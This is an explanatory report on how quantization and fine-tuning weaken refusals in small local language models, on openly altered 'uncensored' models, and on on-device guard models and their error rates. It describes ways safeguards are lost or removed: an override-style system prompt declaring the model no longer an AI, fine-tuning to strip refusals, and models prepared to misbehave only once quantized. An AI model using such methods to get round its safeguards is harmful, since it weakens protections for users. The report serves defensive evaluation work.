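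### The files people download

Many local users run models stored as GGUF files, a format that both llama.cpp and Ollama use. Labels such as Q8_0, Q4_K_M and Q2_K indicate the approximate number of bits per weight and the rounding method. Q4_K_M, for example, takes about five bits per weight in total.

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested GGUF files of six models, four of them under four billion parameters, along with AWQ and GPTQ versions. A larger language model graded the replies to plain harmful requests. The table gives the largest change in refusal rate, up or down, for any model in each format.

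| Format | Models tested | Largest change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 51.4 |

Q4_K_M did well here, and Kaya also found no significant change in either Qwen2.5-3B or Llama-3.2-3B in that format. This is fairly reassuring for people who download a mid-sized GGUF file, but it does not show that every such file is safe. Kadadekar rejected one of the six Q4_K_M versions after wider checks, and Kaya did not test files made with an importance matrix, a calibration step that some converters add. Someone with an old laptop may have to choose Q3 or Q2, where the losses were larger.

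In seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ versions, refusals fell by between 12 and 68 percentage points on Kadadekar's direct refusal measure, while the quality of ordinary answers held steady or improved. A company that checked only quality would have approved all seven. However, the quality score for Llama-3.2-1B rose by more than eight points. Quantization rarely improves a model that much, so something else may have differed between the versions, such as how the software presented the prompts.

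Kaya's results give another reason not to blame the methods themselves. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ versions of Llama-3.2-3B had refusal rates 23 and 21 points lower than the original's. Kaya's AWQ version of the same model showed no significant change on jailbreak prompts, and the GPTQ version complied slightly less often than the original. The two researchers used different programs to make the files and different prompts to test them. Seeing "AWQ" in a file name therefore gives a user very little information about whether the model will decline a request.

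Some quantized files fail altogether. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) covers files in public repositories that do not work, and Kaya made a GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-3B but had to exclude it because it was so damaged. The MXFP4 version of that model had a subtler fault. In about a tenth of its replies to harmless prompts, it went on to invent the user's next message. Someone can also deliberately prepare a model to behave well at full precision and misbehave only after quantization.

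### Evidence from larger and older models

Much of the research concerns models with seven billion parameters or more. In *MOMAT*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested two Llama 2 models before and after W4A8 quantization, using two sets of harmful instructions, AdvBench and Malicious Instruct. The tests were background to a filter they propose for harmful requests.

| Model | Test set | Attack success rate, original | Attack success rate, W4A8 |
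|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | AdvBench | 9.0% | 8.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | Malicious Instruct | 21.0% | 19.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | AdvBench | 28.1% | 32.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | Malicious Instruct | 25.0% | 28.0% |

The 13B model barely changed and the 7B model got somewhat worse. *MOMAT* concludes that smaller models have less spare capacity to absorb the rounding, which would make quantization riskier for models small enough to run on a phone. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from two models of one family, released in 2023, and the differences are three or four points without error bars. The paper is also inconsistent about the 7B model, since its discussion of a chart gives 28.1% and 25.0% as the rates after quantization.

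Quantization had smaller effects on other large models. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that Gemma-7B gave unsafe answers to 6.9% of English jailbreak prompts at full precision, and to between 6.1% and 7.3% under AWQ, GPTQ and two 8-bit methods. The rate for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 16.0% to 17.5% under AWQ, well within the variation between repeated runs. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier findings that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserves or improves a model's trustworthiness compared with coarser compression.

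There is some evidence that quantization changes the behaviour of smaller models more. In the tests by Li, Huang and colleagues, 4-bit quantization changed the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B on 6 of the 100 prompts and that of Llama-3.2-1B on 21. But it changed Mistral-7B on 18 and the much smaller Gemma-2-2B on only 5, and most of the changes in Llama-3.2-1B were towards refusing. A developer of a 3B model could reasonably conclude that individual answers may be less stable after quantization. The percentages for larger models are a poor guide to how far its own attack success rate will move, especially if the file leaves the activations at 16 bits.

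### What an attack success rate leaves out

An attack success rate depends on the model, the prompts, how replies are generated and how they are graded. Kaya's unaltered Llama-3.2-3B scored 6.4% on plain requests and 45% on jailbreaks. Both figures accurately describe how often the model complies, so a vendor could choose to report the lower one.

The system prompt matters too. *Q-resafe* (2025) reports separate rates for different system prompts, including one that tells the model it is no longer an AI language model and must always carry out the user's instructions. A person running a model locally can easily write the same prompt.

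Another setting, the temperature, controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Many tests set it to zero, so the model always picks the most likely word, while people chatting with a local model usually set it higher. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made Llama-based models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on Mistral-based ones. A copy that passes a safety test at zero may therefore do worse at the settings people use.

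Grading replies introduces larger errors. Li, Huang and colleagues cut replies off after 64 tokens and counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of several words or phrases, including "sorry", "illegal" and "dangerous", so a fake bank email that opened with "We are sorry for the inconvenience" would have counted as a refusal. Kadadekar compared keyword matching with grading by a language model and found that the two refusal rates differed by 65 percentage points for the Q4_K_M version of Mistral-7B.

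Language models grade replies better than keyword lists do, but they also make mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with Kadadekar's main grader on about 90% of replies, and switching graders did not clear any of the versions that Kadadekar had flagged as dangerous. Both graders were automatic, though, so they could make the same mistakes. Kaya labelled 800 replies by hand and found much more harm than an automatic grader had. For Qwen2.5-3B, in the test that supplied the start of the reply, Kaya's labels imply that 38% of replies were harmful, compared with the grader's 21%. Many of these replies were cut off at 128 tokens, just as the model was starting to comply. Kaya counted such replies as harmful, while the grader tended not to, because the harmful content had not yet appeared.

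The choice of measure affects the main result. Both measures show that quantization raised Qwen2.5-3B's harmful rate, by 6 points according to the grader and by 19 according to Kaya's labels, although the second estimate is uncertain and could be as low as 6.

A model can also get a perfect safety score because it is too broken to answer properly. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety*, quantizing Gemma-7B with SmoothQuant left it giving invalid answers to 99.8% of prompts and unsafe answers to none, for an attack success rate of zero. Evaluators can avoid mistaking such a model for a safe one by reporting invalid answers separately or checking how often it refuses harmless requests. Even when measured well, the attack success rate counts all harmful answers equally, so a crude insult can count as much as working instructions for fraud.

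### Testing the copy that people will run

Kaya recommends using 8 bits where memory allows, since none of the 8-bit copies showed a significant change after correcting for the number of tests. For a model with three billion parameters, an 8-bit file is roughly 3 GB, compared with 1.7 GB at 4 bits. Where only a 4-bit copy will fit, Kaya recommends testing that exact file against the original with the same prompts, and including an 8-bit copy to show how much the answers vary anyway.

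The test needs enough prompts to detect small changes. When Kaya checked one altered version of Qwen2.5-3B on 150 prompts, its rate of harmful responses appeared to rise by only 0.7 percentage points. On all 562 prompts, the rise was 4.8 points. A product builder who tries twenty harmful prompts before a release will notice if the model has stopped refusing altogether, but would almost certainly miss a change of this size.

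Kadadekar proposes a first check that takes less work than a direct test: whether a quantized model still phrases its refusals as the original did. Versions that had lost many refusals also tended to begin the remaining ones in more varied ways. The check flagged all ten of the dangerous or nearly dangerous versions in the study and cleared 23 of the 45 quantized ones. Kadadekar tuned it on those same versions, so it could do worse on others and cannot replace a direct test.

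The model developer can run such tests on its own quantized files, but it cannot test every file that others make. Nakka and colleagues want repositories such as Hugging Face to require automated safety checks before a converter publishes a file, and want companies that ship models in apps and operating systems to test the quantized version. These tests need little computing power. Kaya ran the whole study, with dozens of model versions, in about 108 hours on one Apple computer with 16 GB of memory. A company that puts a model on thousands of phones can easily do that, but a volunteer who converts every new model within a day of its release may not have the time.

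## How local fine-tuning affects safety behaviour

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights to make it behave differently, and it can weaken refusals far more than quantization, which changes the weights only to make the file smaller. A company that fine-tunes a small model on questions about its products may find that the model now also answers requests it used to decline. Other people fine-tune models specifically to remove the refusals. The company will be willing to use a method that preserves safety tuning, but people who want to remove the refusals will not.

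### What an adapter changes

Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. Each matrix turns one list of numbers into another. In a model with about three billion parameters, one of them might have 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns:

3,072 × 3,072 = 9,437,184 weights

Full fine-tuning adjusts all of these. The most common kind of adapter, called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves them alone and trains two thin matrices instead. One has 3,072 rows and 16 columns, the other 16 rows and 3,072 columns:

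(3,072 × 16) + (16 × 3,072) = 98,304 weights

That is about 1% of the original number. Multiplying the thin matrices together gives a full-sized table of changes, which the program adds to the original:

new matrix = original matrix + (tall matrix × wide matrix)

The number 16 is the adapter's rank. Everything the adapter does passes through 16 numbers, so it can make only a limited range of changes. If a model had 100 such matrices, the adapter would contain 9.8 million weights and take up about 20 MB at 16 bits per weight. The adapter's maker can publish it as a separate small file or merge it into the model without changing the model's size.

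Adapters save much of the memory needed for fine-tuning because they adjust far fewer weights, and training software stores several extra numbers for each weight it adjusts. In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) needed 28.3 GB to fine-tune a seven-billion-parameter model with an adapter and 68.4 GB without one. They estimate that a single high-end gaming graphics card can handle a model of roughly three billion parameters. Training on this scale also uses a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the original model, far below the one-third threshold for modifiers under the EU AI Act.

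### Losing refusals by accident

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported that harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. As *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* recounts, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. Both models then gave more harmful responses on average. GPT-3.5 Turbo runs only on OpenAI's servers, so the effect is not limited to open-weight models.

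In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, Heimann and Jacob (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with worked solutions. The share of harmful requests that the model refused fell from 95.5% to 81.0%, averaged over five training runs. Its maths accuracy rose from 58.2% to 68.4%, so a product builder who tested only maths would have missed the drop in refusals.

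Much of the fall in refusals of harmful requests reflects a drop in general caution. After fine-tuning, the model also refused fewer harmless requests (7.3%, down from 19.8%), so the gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests narrowed by only two percentage points. A student using a homework app might well prefer the fine-tuned version, but it would answer nearly one in five harmful requests, compared with fewer than one in twenty for the original.

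The type of data used for fine-tuning can greatly affect a model's safety. With the same training recipe, Llama-3.2-3B refused 97.8% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on GSM8K maths problems but only 49.6% after fine-tuning on Alpaca. However, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on GSM8K substantially weakened the safety of another small model, Gemma-2-2B.

Harmless fine-tuning does not always weaken refusals. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a 3B Llama model refused 82% of harmful requests before harmless fine-tuning and 95% after.

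A larger comparison of bigger models helps explain why such results vary. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The attack success rate rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of them. The table covers the main part of the experiment, in which they trained adapters for seven of the models on 1,600 examples from each data set, three times each.

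| Training data | Content | Versions whose attack success rate rose by 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | General instructions | 21 of 21 |
| Dolly | General instructions | 18 of 21 |
| Code-Alpaca | Programming instructions | 15 of 21 |
| GSM8K | Maths problems | 3 of 21 |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 0 of 21 |

Of these datasets, Code-Alpaca is probably the closest to what a code editor's maker would use. All three GSM8K cases involved the same model, OLMo-2-13B. Even with the model and data fixed, the three runs differed by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26, so a builder cannot rely on a check of one run when shipping another.

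Fine-tuning on business data can also weaken a model's safety behaviour. In *SafeCOMM* (2025), fine-tuning on telecommunications data raised Llama 2's harmfulness score on one test from 5.0% to 36.7%. Two models that had gone through a longer form of training on telecommunications text, with no safety tuning afterwards, scored above 70%.

Training settings probably matter too. When Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, it gave harmful answers to only 3% of requests. When Cao and colleagues trained adapters for Llama 3.1 8B on general or programming instructions, its rate of harmful answers rose from under 1% to between 34% and 59%. Their learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, was ten times higher than Tan's. The studies also used different models and graders, so the learning rate may explain only part of the gap, but builders can easily try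 a lower one.

A company's own data may also include harmful material, such as unnoticed abusive or dangerous exchanges in old customer-service chats. When Tan and colleagues replaced 5% of the Alpaca data with harmful examples, the rate of harmful answers rose from 3% to 40%. Raising the share to 20% increased the rate only to 51%, so the first 5% caused most of the increase.

### Why harmless examples weaken refusals

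One explanation for why fine-tuning weakens safety behaviour is that the model forgets its safety tuning as it learns something new. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) takes this view and tests methods for teaching a model a new task without losing an old one. But newer research suggests that fine-tuned models can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Cao and colleagues tested whether a model's activations still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones after fine-tuning. They trained probes, simple formulas that classify requests using these activations, on each original model and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes separated the two groups almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests.

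The result was different a few tokens later. Chat programs add some standard tokens after a request to mark the start of the model's turn, and the model generates the first token of its answer at the last of these. At that point, the versions with weakened refusals typically kept only 38% of the original separation, and the probes missed 39% of the harmful requests. Versions that answered more harmful requests kept less of the separation. However, a probe shows only what information the activations contain, and the model may not use that information.

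*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after training on 100 harmless examples, some models answered up to 85.7% of harmful requests, up from almost none. Their accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. The fine-tuned model still had the signal for refusing, but the signal for complying had become stronger. When the researchers copied activations between the safe and fine-tuned versions, they found that the late layers largely determined whether the model refused.

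These findings fit the argument in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) that safety tuning mainly shapes the first few words of an answer. Even a model without safety tuning will usually continue a refusal that has already begun, because text that starts with an apology and a "cannot" seldom goes on to give instructions. Safety tuning can therefore make a model refuse by changing little more than its opening words. Fine-tuning on Alpaca trains the model to start helping at once, whatever the instruction, which may be why it damages safety more than fine-tuning on maths problems does.

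Guo and colleagues found that giving their fine-tuned models a fixed, refusal-style opening could reduce the attack success rate by 50% without further training. This is strong evidence that openings affect safety, although many harmful answers remained.

Other researchers have blamed particular training examples. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, earlier work found that lists, bullet points and mathematical formats harmed safety the most. Guo and colleagues compared examples that conflicted strongly with safety tuning, examples that conflicted little and a random selection. All three weakened refusals to a similar degree, so a few unusual examples cannot be the whole cause.

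Most of this evidence comes from models with at least seven billion parameters. *Skin-Deep* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between harmful and harmless requests in the activations of 14 models. Qwen2.5-3B had the smallest gap, at 1.7 standard deviations, compared with 2.7 to 3.2 for four models with seven to nine billion parameters. If other small models also have smaller gaps, their refusals may be easier to disturb, but one model cannot establish that.

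### Safer recipes for a product builder

If a fine-tuned model can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, restoring its refusals should not take much training. Guo and colleagues found that a few safety examples were enough. A product builder can include such examples in the training data and test the model before shipping it.

Using an adapter also seems to limit the damage. In the study by Cao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B answered 54% to 84% of harmful requests after full fine-tuning on the three instruction data sets, compared with 34% to 59% after fine-tuning with adapters. Guo and colleagues found similar protection with small data sets, but it weakened as the training data grew.

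Heimann and Jacob propose changing how much each part of an example counts. Ordinary fine-tuning gives every token equal weight. In GSM8K the final answer makes up only about 5% of the tokens, so the worked solution dominates the training. Their method splits the weight equally:

training loss = ½ × average loss on the final answer + ½ × average loss on the working

Each answer token now counts almost ten times as much towards the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. After this training, Qwen2.5-3B refused 85.7% of harmful requests, compared with 81.0% after ordinary training, and its maths accuracy fell by only one point. The method recovered about a third of the lost refusals. Shifting still more weight to the answer raised refusals to 89.2% but lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

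The method works only where a short answer sits inside a longer text. In Alpaca, the answer makes up most of the response, so the method has little to rebalance. Heimann and Jacob acknowledge that the data sets that weaken refusals most tend to be like Alpaca in this respect.

Other methods act on the training data or on the adapter itself. *DataShield* (2026) estimates how far each example would push the model towards general compliance and removes those with the largest effect before training. Guo and colleagues tested a different measure, so their result does not show that DataShield fails, but it does give a builder reason to test the trained model instead of trusting the filter. SaLoRA restricts the adapter to changes that should leave safety behaviour intact. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, the small Llama model's refusal rate was 99% with SaLoRA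 and 95% with an ordinary adapter. But when 5% of the training data was harmful, the attack success rate with SaLoRA was still 84%.

### Restoring refusals during quantization

Product builders who ship a local model usually quantize it after fine-tuning, and Tan and colleagues use that step to repair its safety behaviour. Their method, Q-realign, starts with the original model. In each layer, a probe learns to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Q-realign then quantizes the fine-tuned model, choosing the scales and other rounding settings with a different goal for each kind of request:

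- for a harmless request, keep the layer's output close to what it was before quantization;
- for a harmful request, make log(1 + e^(−score)) small, where the score is positive if the probe places the request on the harmful side and negative if it does not.

A harmful request with a score of −3 adds about 3.05 to the total that Q-realign is designed to reduce, while one with a score of 3 adds only 0.05. Q-realign therefore adjusts the rounding settings to move harmful requests back to the side where the original model would have refused them. Tan and colleagues used 500 harmful and 500 harmless examples to train and test the probes, and 150 harmful and 50 harmless ones to choose the rounding settings. The method does not need written refusals. For a model with seven billion parameters, it took about 40 minutes on one gaming graphics card.

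Tan and colleagues compared Q-realign with ordinary fine-tuning and four other protective methods on Llama 2 7B. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received a harmful answer after fine-tuning on Alpaca mixed with different shares of harmful examples.

| Method | What it does | No harmful data | 5% harmful | 20% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Adds no protection | 3.1 | 40.4 | 51.0 |
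| SafeLoRA | Corrects the finished adapter | 2.5 | 36.7 | 41.0 |
| Panacea | Adds protective changes to the weights | 2.1 | 12.9 | 41.4 |
| Lisa | Trains for safety alongside the task | 1.7 | 11.0 | 23.3 |
| PTST | Adds a safety instruction only after training | 1.0 | 11.5 | 19.6 |
| Q-realign | Adjusts the rounding | 0.8 | 7.9 | 11.0 |

Q-realign did best in every column, and general accuracy was similar for all six. A small company may still prefer PTST because it requires no extra computation. The company fine-tunes the model without a safety instruction, then adds one to the system prompt. On a local model, though, the user may be able to edit that prompt, whereas Q-realign changes the weights.

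The results were less good at the precision most local users run. When 10% of the training data was harmful, the rate of harmful answers was 8.7% with 8-bit weights and activations, and 13.6% with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. Both are far below the 44.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. With 4-bit weights and activations, the rate fell to 2.9%, but only because the model was barely working. It scored 28% on a four-option multiple-choice test, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

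Tan and colleagues tested Q-realign on models with seven to nine billion parameters, so they did not show whether it works on a 3B model. They measured harmful answers and task accuracy, which would not show whether the repaired model had begun refusing harmless requests. They also built Q-realign on the OmniQuant quantization method, so someone who ships GGUF files would have to adapt it.

All these recipes work only if the builder chooses to follow them. Someone who wants a model without refusals can leave out the safety examples, choose an ordinary adapter and quantize the result in the usual way.

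### Models altered on purpose

Users can download models that other people have already altered to remove the refusals. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) counted 8,608 repositories of apparently altered models on Hugging Face as of 9 September 2025. A repository usually holds one model, sometimes in several versions.

To find altered models, Sokhansanj used a program that searched model names, tags and descriptions for 18 terms, including "uncensored", "jailbreak", "unsafe" and "roleplay", then filtered out models that do not generate text, such as image generators. The count therefore depends on how people labelled their models, and Sokhansanj tested only a few to see how they behaved. A model for playing characters in an adventure game could match "roleplay" even if its refusals were unchanged, and a guard model, which detects unsafe content, could match "unsafe". One of the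 accounts with the most repositories is called AlignmentResearch, which suggests that some of the files were made for safety research. The search would also have missed altered models whose makers used none of these terms.

There are more repositories than distinct alterations. If three converters each publish a quantized copy of the same altered model, they add three to the count. A single account, apparently belonging to one person, held 18.5% of the repositories.

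The repositories of altered models had about 43 million recorded downloads. This is a poor guide to the number of users, because one person may download a model many times, and a cloud server may download it again whenever it starts. A single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38 million downloads. The altered models made up less than half a percent of the more than two million models on the site.

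Even so, the study offers useful evidence of how these models spread. New ones appeared much faster in the second half of 2024 than before. More than half of the repositories contained GGUF files, which are ready to run locally. The most common size was about eight billion parameters, with a smaller peak around three billion, so people are also altering models small enough for phones. Models from 20 accounts made up 86% of the downloads. Hugging Face could therefore address most of this activity by dealing with a few accounts, although their owners or users could upload the files elsewhere.

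Sokhansanj also tested 20 altered models and five unaltered ones on harmful prompts. The altered models complied with 74.1% of the prompts on average, and the unaltered ones with 18.8%. For a group of prompts that included writing a phishing script, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75%. An altered model would probably write the fake bank email on the first attempt.

Individual altered models complied with between 35% and 96% of the prompts, so the label "uncensored" does not reliably indicate how often a model will comply. Some prompts tested whether a model followed Chinese political rules, and answering those would not be dangerous in most countries. Sokhansanj found that a model's size made little difference, but the smallest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so this is not direct evidence about models with three billion.

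### Defences built in before release

Only the model developer can try to make a model resist later alteration, and it has to do so before publishing the weights. One approach is to filter dangerous material out of the original training data. Fine-tuning can easily make a model willing to answer a question again, but teaching it knowledge it never learned is harder.

Casper and colleagues report that filtering training data has greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons, and that some filtered models withstood thousands of steps of later fine-tuning. One filter used less than 1% of the computing power of the training that followed, though it also removed many harmless documents. Another study, however, found a filter ineffective when applied to OpenAI's gpt-oss.

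Filtering works best for whole fields of technical knowledge. According to Casper and colleagues, it does not make refusals or polite language more durable. It would also not prevent the fake bank email, which requires only good English and a rough idea of how banks write to their customers. A model needs mostly the same skills to write a legitimate letter from a bank. Researchers have not yet established how well filtering works for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

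A user can also supply missing knowledge in the prompt. One filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a relevant textbook or scientific paper. Connecting a local model to a search tool may weaken the protection in the same way.

The other approach, tamper-resistant training, is meant to make the finished weights hard to alter. Some methods simulate later attacks during training, and others disrupt the activations associated with dangerous topics. Their developers often report that a model withstood thousands of harmful training examples. But when other researchers attack the same models, the best defences last only several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and many fail within dozens. The methods that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent.

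A defence that withstands several hundred steps of training would cover some ordinary fine-tuning, such as the 200-step runs on harmless data by Cao and colleagues, so it might help a careful builder avoid accidental damage. However, Casper and colleagues discuss these defences mainly as protection against harmful training, so the builder would have to test whether they also preserve refusals when the data are harmless.

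Even thousands of training steps may be only a small obstacle to a determined person. Casper and colleagues estimate that this training could take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they are unsure whether finding suitable data would slow anyone down much. A defence also has to hold against the most skilled person who tries to break it, because that person can publish the altered model for everyone else to download.

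## Safeguards a product builder can put on the device

A product builder can restore some of the protection that a local model lacks. Most of the measures below work offline, but updates and failure reports need an occasional connection.

| Measure | What it stops | Memory and delay | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | Many harmful requests or answers | Roughly 30 to 800 MB, and from a tenth of a second to a few seconds | The builder, or a user who alters the program |
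| Fixed output format | Answers outside the expected form | Almost none | The builder, or a user who alters the program |
| Narrow permissions and human approval | Damaging actions, whatever prompted them | Almost none, apart from the user's time | Often the user, through a setting that an employer can lock |
| Checksum or signature | Damaged or swapped files | A few seconds at installation | A user who installs the file another way |
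| Update channel | Continued use of a faulty version | An occasional download | A user who declines updates or stays offline |
| Consented reporting | Nothing directly, but the builder learns of failures | Almost none | The user, by refusing consent |
| Tests on the shipped file | Faults that the tests reveal before release | None on the device | The builder, by skipping them |

### Guard models small enough for a phone

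The smallest guard models read only the request. In *LiteLMGuard*, Nakka, Dani and colleagues (2025) trained one with 15 million parameters, which would take up about 30 MB at 16 bits per parameter. It took about 135 milliseconds to check each request on three phones. The researchers used it to screen requests to seven small models, testing 170 harmful instructions both as written and inside two kinds of jailbreak prompt. On average, the guard prevented at least 87% of the unsafe replies.

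On its own test set, LiteLMGuard misclassified fewer than 3% of the requests a model should answer and fewer than 3% of those it should decline. The phone tests used only harmful instructions, so they do not show how often it would block everyday requests. LiteLMGuard also cannot catch a dangerous answer to a request that looked harmless.

Meta's Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 can also check answers. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta shrank a 2.8 GB guard model to 440 MB by removing some layers, quantizing the rest and training the result to imitate a larger guard. Running it alongside a 1.7 GB model would increase the memory needed by about a quarter. On a Motorola phone, it took up to 2.5 seconds to start giving a verdict. It wrongly flagged 8.4% of harmless English examples. Meta did not publish a separate figure for how often it missed harmful content.

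That guard dates from 2024, and newer ones of similar size do better. *TRACE* (2026) lists a 2025 Llama Guard, but its 12 billion parameters are too many for most phones. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) compared their own guard with 34 others. The table shows four guards with no more than about a billion parameters. The English score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a guard misses harmful content or blocks harmless content. The error rates come from plain requests in Russian.

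| Guard | Parameters | English score | Harmless Russian requests blocked | Harmful Russian requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-1B (2024) | 1 billion | 0.73 | 9% | 32% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B (2025) | 0.6 billion | 0.85 | 7% | 14% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-0.6B (2026) | 0.6 billion | 0.86 | 3% | 12% |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro (2026) | 0.6 billion | 0.82 | 2% | 5% |

The last row deserves the least weight, because the team that made HiveTraceGuard-Pro also wrote the Russian test and used it during development. Llama Guard also had the lowest English score of the four, so language alone doesn't explain its weak results.

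A guard can also check an answer while the model is still writing it. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes an open-weight guard with 0.8 billion parameters that estimates, after each token, how likely the answer is to be unsafe. It stops the answer if one estimate reaches 97.5% or two in a row reach 70%. An early version based its estimates largely on the request rather than the answer. Given one safe and one unsafe answer to the same request, it classified both correctly only 13.9% of the time. The developers corrected much of this by training the guard on such pairs.

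HaloGuard's published speeds were measured on a data-centre processor, so a builder would have to measure the delay on a laptop. Many newer devices contain a processor designed for neural networks, which may reduce the delay. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports about 22 milliseconds per request on such a processor. However, *GLiNER Guard* (2026) reports that its compact, fast models performed worse than larger ones on answers and on languages other than English.

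Another design compares each request with stored examples. The filter that Li and colleagues propose in *MOMAT* searches about 162,000 examples in 150 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi 5. On standard test sets, it cut the success rate of attacks on two quantized seven-billion-parameter models to zero without increasing refusals of harmless requests. However, the examples alone would take up about 660 MB, and the filter may not work as well on new prompts as it did on these well-known ones.

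### How many harmless requests a guard blocks

Because harmful requests are usually rare, even a fairly accurate guard can block more harmless requests than harmful ones. Take 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and a guard that catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest:

- harmful requests stopped: 10 × 0.90 = 9;
- harmless requests blocked: 990 × 0.05 ≈ 50.

About 85% of the blocked requests are therefore harmless. The same guard would have very different effects in a code assistant and a health app. The shares of harmful requests below are invented for illustration.

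| Product | Harmful requests per 1,000 | Harmful stopped | Harmful missed | Harmless blocked | Harmless blocked per harmful stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 10 | 9 | 1 | 50 | 5.5 |
| Code assistant | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50 | 56 |
| Health app | 50 | 45 | 5 | 48 | 1.1 |

Programmers would soon turn off a code assistant that blocked one suggestion in twenty. Many of their harmless requests can look harmful, such as when they ask how to kill a process or when security engineers ask how an attack works so that they can fix the flaw. The delay added by the guard is also a problem when suggestions must appear in a fraction of a second. A builder could require stronger evidence before blocking. Suppose that lowered the wrong-block rate to 0.5% and the catch rate to 60%. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, the guard would block about five harmless requests and stop an average of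 0.6 harmful ones per 1,000. The builder could also leave single-line suggestions unchecked and run the guard only on the chat panel, where someone might ask for a fake bank email.

In a health app, a dangerous request that gets through could come from someone planning an overdose, so it may be worth blocking more harmless requests by mistake. But a nurse or a parent whose child has swallowed some tablets might ask about the same dose, and refusing to answer the parent could itself do harm. The app can respond to flagged requests with a poison-control number and reviewed advice instead of just refusing, which makes a mistaken block much less harmful.

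The 5% figure may also be too low for a health app, because harmless medical questions share many words with harmful ones. HaloGuard wrongly blocked 4.9% of safe answers on one test set and missed 30.1% of harmful ones. On another, with the same settings, it wrongly blocked 27.0% and missed 7.9%. At 27%, the health app would block about 257 harmless requests out of every 1,000 requests it receives.

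Other guards' results vary similarly between tests. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), an independent comparison of 33 systems, found that the best caught 93% to 96% of harmful content, and most of these wrongly blocked less than 1% of safe content. Its main test left out borderline cases. *Semalith v1.4* (2026) reports that IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3, one of the guards that scored under 1% in *BELLS-O*, flagged 54.9% of the examples labelled safe in a different set. A builder can learn more by testing a guard on a few hundred typical requests from its own users than by reading a published leaderboard.

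A high catch rate also overstates how much protection a guard adds. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that guards were worst at catching the harmful requests the model itself would answer.

### Several checks around one model

SAFESHIELD combines guards with other checks. Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026), in *SAFESHIELD*, built it around Qwen3-4B, and it handles each request in four stages:

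1. The input check admits requests that match a list of harmless patterns. It rejects others if they match a harmful pattern or if a small detector flags them as a jailbreak.
2. The second stage classifies the user's intent, so that a sign of self-harm, for example, can trigger special instructions to the model.
3. The third stage searches the builder's documents for passages that could support an answer.
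4. The output check screens the answer for harm, generates several versions to see whether they agree, and compares the answer with any passages found.

In a test with 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, SAFESHIELD blocked 88% of the harmful ones and 10.5% of the harmless ones. Qwen3-4B alone declined 69% and 1.5%. Applied to 1,000 requests with 10 harmful ones, these rates give the cost of the extra protection:

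| | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B alone | 6.9 | 15 |
| With SAFESHIELD | 8.8 | 104 |

The added checks would block about two more harmful requests and about 89 more harmless ones. That might suit a health app that responds gently to flagged requests, but few programmers would tolerate it.

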